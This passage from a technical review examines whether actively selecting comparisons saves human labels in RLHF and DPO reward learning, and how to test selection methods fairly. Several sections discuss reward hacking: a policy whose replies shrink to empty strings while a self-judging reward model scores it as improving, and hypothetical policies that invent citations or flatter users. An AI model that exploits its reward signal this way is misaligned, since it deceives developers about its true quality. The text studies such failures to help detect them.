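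Each of these rules relies on the posterior, so each can end labeling while the policy exploits an error that the posterior has ruled out. Before stopping, people should also compare the optimized policy's highest-scoring responses with ordinary ones, as described earlier. If none of 100 such responses is an exploit, the true exploit rate could still be as high as 3%. The result also applies only to the tested policy, because the policy can learn new exploits if training continues after labeling ends.

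### Signs of trouble

Selection can fail in several ways, and a rising reward score reveals none of them:

| What goes wrong | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection chases label noise | People agree less on selected comparisons than on random ones | Have a second person label some of each |
| The posterior overestimates uncertainty | Selected batches improve the reward model less than their scores suggest | Rescore the batch with a separately trained ensemble |
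| The reward model is too simple | Its error on random comparisons levels off well above the label noise | Fit a more flexible model to the same labels |
| Selection skews the training data | Accuracy rises on selected comparisons but falls on random ones | Retrain with a larger random share |
| The exploit is outside the pool | Scores rise, but people stop preferring the newer policy | Optimize a fresh policy and label its top responses |

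Several of these checks need randomly chosen comparisons. The developer can reserve about a tenth of each batch for random pairs from the current policy and keep them out of training. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. A further random share, used for training, provides a baseline for judging active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes this comparison with equal numbers of labels. However, random pairs are a poor test for rare exploits because few of them contain one.

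Second labels on the random pairs show how accurate a reward model could be. Melo and colleagues report that labelers typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, even a perfect reward model could predict at most 72% to 85% of single labels. A model whose accuracy levels off near that limit has probably learned what it can from the labels, while one whose accuracy levels off far below it may be too simple.

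Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated assistive-robot users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes in nonlinear ways. A linear reward model stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong. A Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships, kept improving with the same method of choosing questions, but it had an advantage because the simulated preferences also came from a Gaussian process. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about did much more harm than including irrelevant ones.

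The same simulations illustrate overestimated uncertainty. With eight outcomes, information gain needed 563 questions to reduce the error to 10%, while random choice needed 958. With the largest number of outcomes, information gain needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to choose questions in regions with little data, where the sampled reward functions disagreed only because each extrapolated differently. Their own rule, which looks one question ahead and favors questions that help settle many undecided comparisons, needed 413 questions with eight outcomes and kept its advantage with the largest number.

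Rescoring a batch with a second ensemble, trained on separate labels, can reveal part of this problem. If the first ensemble estimates an average of 0.40 bits per comparison and the second estimates 0.20, about half of the first figure came from selecting comparisons whose information was overestimated. The check will miss any overestimate that both ensembles share. Test developers calibrate their items twice for the same reason.

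Skewed data do the most harm when the reward model is too simple, because its best fit then depends on which comparisons people label. Weighting can correct this if the developer selects comparisons at random, with known probabilities. A comparison that was three times as likely to be selected gets a third of the weight. If the developer always selects the top-scoring comparisons, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

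When people stop preferring the newer policy, the developer should stop training and look for what that policy's highest-scoring responses have in common. The next batch should then compare responses that have that pattern with responses that lack it. After refitting the reward model, the developer is safer restarting from the original policy than repairing the latest one, because overoptimized policies rarely recovered in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

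## Does active selection save labels?

Estimates of the share of labels that active selection saves range from zero to 90%. The 90% estimate includes the effects of other changes, and the finding of no benefit is for a selection rule that doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward.

### A tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a policy with 9 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma model. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had itself learned from real human choices, played the labeler. There were 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each. The researchers measured each policy's win rate, which is the average probability that the simulated labeler prefers its response to the starting policy's, over 1,000 new prompts. They compared four ways of collecting labels:

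| Version | Source of responses | Training | Pair sent to the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random pair out of 16 responses |
| Online with selection | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Pair out of 16 with the most varied predictions |

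Online training with selection needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. These two methods, in the top and bottom rows, differ in every column. The online versions also add a small constant to the training signal, without which the policy's performance eventually collapsed. The tenfold saving therefore combines the effects of fresh responses, frequent updates, the added constant and selection.

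Comparing the two online versions comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection each bring enormous gains, but they show the gap between these versions only as curves and don't state how many labels selection alone saves. They also don't say how many runs each curve represents. The version with selection has a slightly different reward model, with a small network on top instead of a single linear layer. This probably matters little, since the small network did not help the other versions.

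An example from Asghari and colleagues shows how selection could help. A prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among pairs of the policy's 16 responses, predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair teaches the reward model almost nothing, and random selection will sometimes pick such pairs. A simple filter that discards near-duplicates might give some of the same benefit without an ensemble, but they did not test one.

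They also project that a million labels with online training and selection would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's results with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants. The offline results stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000. Small errors in b then matter a great deal. If the true b were 10% lower than the fitted one and the curve still passed through the same point at 200,000 labels, the offline method would need 2.6 billion labels instead of a billion. If b were 10% higher, it would need about 460 million.

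Even without extrapolation, a ratio of label counts can make a small improvement look large. If b were 0.05, ten times as many labels would raise the win rate from 70% to only 73%. Researchers whose method improved the win rate by those 3 points could then truthfully claim a tenfold saving in labels.

### Random pairs as the baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares active selection with random pairs from the current policy. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and learned by online DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. The judges labeling the pairs were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. Both methods had the same labeling and training budget, and the researchers ran each combination of dataset, judge and policy three times.

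Random pairs led to a higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 judges, random pairs did better in all six combinations. The 7-billion-parameter policy that learned from the full GPT-5 model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time with random pairs and 49.0% with selected ones, so it did not improve with selected pairs.

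The selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which DPO calculates from how much training has raised each response's probability. Neither step measures uncertainty about the reward. High entropy may only mean that a prompt has many good answers, and a large difference means that the policy is already confident about which response is better. If the difference is 4 points, the policy predicts the label with 98% confidence. A label that matches the prediction then produces an update only 4% as large as a label on a pair with equal implied rewards, other things being equal. The rule is therefore useful mainly when the policy is often confident about the wrong response.

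Selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training instead of 9. That slowdown is serious when a model supplies the labels, but much less so when people do. The training settings imply that each cycle covers 64 comparisons, which would take people about an hour at 56 seconds each. The extra 172 seconds of computation would add about 5% to that hour.

Active selection seemed to prevent some runs from collapsing. With Gemma-2B, the harmlessness data and a safety-focused judge, average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under random selection and barely changed under active selection. With a weaker judge, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. The variation between runs suggests that, with each judge, one in three of the random-selection runs collapsed.

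Across all 27 combinations, however, the average fell by more than 9 points in six when pairs were random and in three when they were selected. If each drop came from one collapsed run, then 6 of 81 runs collapsed with random pairs and 3 of 81 with selected pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take about 600 runs of each method. In two of the three combinations where a run collapsed with selected pairs, one also collapsed with random pairs.

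A policy's win rate can rise even as its responses become useless. As Gemma-2B trained against the safety-focused judge, its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, and the judge evidently rated it above a real answer. The same judge supplied the labels and measured the win rate, so the exploit counted as an improvement.

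### Querying near-ties

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, take the opposite approach and ask about pairs whose implied rewards are close. Their method, ADPO, goes through a dataset of 62,000 pairs. It requests a label if the implied difference is less than 1.5, which means that the policy's confidence in its prediction is below 82%. Otherwise, it trains on its own prediction as if that were the label, which is called a pseudo-label. The researchers measured the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

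| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selection without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| Selection with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO needs about half as many labels as ordinary DPO, but the saving may have another explanation. In the table, ordinary DPO had already reached nearly its full score with 35,700 labels, so most of the remaining 26,000 were unnecessary even without selection. Selection alone did slightly worse than stopping early, so the pseudo-labels account for the improvement.

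The improvement is also narrow. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than ordinary DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five benchmarks. The 59.01 score is the best result from four thresholds, and the other three gave scores between 58.1 and 58.8.

Pseudo-labels could make overoptimization worse. In the invented example with the quirky citations, the reward model is 98% confident that people will prefer the quirky response. ADPO would record that response as the winner without collecting a human label, and training on this pseudo-label would strengthen the error.

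The theory behind the method supports a stronger claim than the experiment does. For a related algorithm with a linear reward, Ji and colleagues prove that the number of labels stays below a limit proportional to d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, however long training lasts. Here d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best response to any prompt and a worse one. With 10 features and a gap of 0.1, d²/Δ² is 10,000. With the 512 last-layer weights of a small language model and the same gap, it is about 26 million. The algorithm also requires the value of Δ in advance, and Ji and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't apply to ADPO.

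Zhao and Jun prove a stronger result for their own rule, which prioritizes pairs whose winner is still in doubt. If no reward difference exceeds 4 points, the main term in its label count is within a factor of about 7 of a limit that no reliable method can beat, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires the algorithm to collect a second set of labels on all the pairs it selected, because the statistical guarantee fails for labels that influenced which pairs were selected next. They also leave open how a better reward model affects the policy that trains on it.

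### Querying unfamiliar pairs

The best recent evidence for selection in DPO comes from a rule that does measure uncertainty. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, score each pair by

√(Δgᵀ V⁻¹ Δg)

where Δg is the difference between the gradients of the two implied rewards, and V adds up ΔgΔgᵀ for the pairs already selected. A gradient shows how a response's implied reward would change if each weight changed slightly. A pair scores highly if it depends on combinations of weights that earlier pairs did not test. This resembles the last-layer Laplace approximation, but the gradients cover more of the network and the factor p(1 − p) is missing. The missing factor is an advantage for finding exploits, since a pair with an unfamiliar quirk can score highly even if the policy is 98% confident about the winner.

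In each round, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. A reward model trained on human choices labeled the selected pairs and later scored the policy's responses to 100 prompts. Across three models and two datasets, policies trained on ActiveDPO's pairs generally got higher rewards than those trained on random pairs. With the largest model (7 billion parameters), the methods ended with about the same reward on one dataset. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and are likely to do so on very noisy data.

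They also tested a rule that uses the difference in implied reward, much like the one in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. It did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. Their explanation is that early in training, the policy is often wrong about pairs with a large difference, so labeling them corrects it. Later, the policy is mostly right about such pairs, so labeling them adds little. Two research groups have now found this rule unreliable, which is a reason to avoid it but not to give up on active selection.

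Another of their experiments suggests that savings may not carry over from one policy to another. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The same dataset produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other.

### Older tests on robots and games

The results were already mixed in 2017. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and chose those on which three reward models disagreed most. Choosing pairs at random instead improved performance on some tasks. These tests used 700 simulated labels and five runs for each robot task, and about 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. The researchers suggested that a rule based on the value of information would be better, but left it to future work.

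*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of robot tasks with simulated labelers who make mistakes, skip questions or pay most attention to the end of a clip. On a four-legged walking task, with ten runs per method, choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random, but choosing pairs that covered a wide range of behavior did not. The uncertain pairs produced more ties, but the robot learned more from them. All the methods picked from all of the robot's past behavior, so the random baseline included many outdated clips. Lee and colleagues found that the effects of such design choices vary by task.

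The length of each clip may matter more than which clips people compare. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with different preferences, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large helped only modestly more than choosing at random. The amount of behavior each question covered made a bigger difference. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame, and that people took longer to judge them.

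### Why the results differ

Put side by side, the tests turn out to ask different questions:

| Test | What the rule favors | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement within an ensemble | Offline training on random pairs | One-tenth of the labels |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Varied prompts and large implied differences | Random pairs from the current policy | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 combinations |
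| Ji and colleagues | Small implied differences | Every label in a fixed dataset | About half the labels, with pseudo-labels |
| Lin and colleagues | Unfamiliar gradients | Random pairs from the current policy | Generally higher reward for equal labels |
| Christiano and colleagues | Disagreement among three models | Random clips | Better on some tasks, worse on others |
| Lee and colleagues | Disagreement or entropy | Random clips from all past behavior | Better on a four-legged robot |

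Different baselines explain much of the contrast between the top two rows. Offline labels cover responses from a policy that soon changes during training, so any method that keeps collecting fresh responses has an advantage. Random pairs from the current policy have the same advantage and take almost no computation to choose.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that a capable policy's own responses are already so informative that selection adds little. This may be true of some policies, but Asghari and colleagues attribute gains to selection among a 9-billion-parameter policy's own responses. How much the responses vary probably matters more than where they came from. If 15 of 16 responses make the same point, a random pair includes the other one only one time in eight, whereas a good selection rule will usually find it.

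A separate reward model can also make a good label more useful. In DPO, the policy trains only on pairs that someone has labeled. In the online versions that Asghari and colleagues tested, the reward model also scores new responses, so each batch of 64 labels leads to policy updates on 256 pairs. An informative label improves the scores for all of those pairs. Asghari and colleagues report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

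Simulated labelers probably make active selection look better than it would be with people, because hard questions take them no extra time and they rarely miss hidden flaws. Melo and colleagues used human labels, but they measured how well the reward model predicted people's choices, not the quality of a policy trained on it.

Results can vary by task even with the same kind of selection rule. Information Directed Reward Learning, for example, greatly reduced regret on some simulated robots but did worse than random selection on another.

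### What none of these tests measures

None of these tests shows whether the selected labels remove the exploit that a strong optimizer would find. Most of them stop training the policy at a preset point and report an average. If a policy has learned to invent citations on 2% of prompts, its win rate falls by only 2 points, even if each case turns a certain win into a certain loss. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error can be as high as 1.6 points, so the test could easily miss the problem. Further optimization might then spread the behavior to half of all prompts.

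Using the same model as labeler and judge hides a different kind of failure. The policy may find a response that this model overrates, as with the empty replies, and a more efficient selection rule would only help the policy find it sooner. Treating the simulated labeler's judgments as true quality is a reasonable way to test how fast a reward model learns, but it doesn't show whether people would like the policy's responses.

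The benchmark scores in *Random Is Hard to Beat* are a useful safeguard because they come from outside the training loop. They can detect a policy that has stopped answering, but not one that answers test questions correctly but also flatters its users.

### A fair test

A fair test would change only the selection rule and keep the starting policy, reward model, training procedure and number of tuning attempts the same. If one method uses an ensemble, the random baseline should use one too, because an ensemble may improve the policy even when it isn't used to choose comparisons.

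The methods also have to select from the same candidate responses. This is difficult in online training, since the policies diverge after the first batch and soon generate different responses. The test therefore needs two stages. In the first, all the methods select from one fixed pool, which isolates the effect of selection. In the second, each method runs the full training loop with its own policy, which shows whether the effect lasts.

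Random pairs from the current policy are the essential baseline. Two other baselines would show whether a complicated rule is worth using. One picks random pairs after discarding near-duplicates, and the other pairs the highest-scoring of many responses with an ordinary one. Responses on which models disagree may be longer than average or have unusual scores, so for rules based on disagreement, Afrin and Shihab propose also comparing the selected prompts with random ones matched for length, and with others matched for initial score. If the matched prompts work just as well, disagreement did not cause the improvement. Their pilot compared the selected prompts only with unmatched random ones.

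Each method should get the same amount of labeler time, not the same number of labels. The comparison should also include computing costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25. At those prices, a selection rule that halved the labels but doubled the computing would have cost more overall.

Three runs per method are too few to detect modest gains. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is common among the stable runs in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 16 runs of each method. That many runs is practical with small models, and a few runs with a large model can then show whether the result carries over.

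The main measurement should be how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger, including how high it rises, where it peaks and how far it falls afterward. Tests could use best-of-n sampling with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 responses, or reinforcement learning stopped at several distances from the starting policy. A gold reward model that supplied none of the labels can score responses at every setting, and people with plenty of time and access to sources can check the strongest one.

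Researchers could answer the neglected question by planting an exploit. They could train the initial reward model to overrate a known quirk, make sure the starting policy produces it once in a thousand responses, and have labelers penalize it. They would then measure how many hours of labeling each method needs before the optimized policy stops using the quirk. They should run this test once with an ensemble whose members disagree about the quirk and once with one whose members all overrate it. Rules based on disagreement should do well in the first case but may do no better than random choice in the second.

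Studies should report averages together with the result of the worst run, the quality of the worst 5% of responses and the share of responses that contain an exploit. A developer who will train a large model only once may reasonably choose a method that never collapses over one that averages 2 points more but collapses in one run out of ten.
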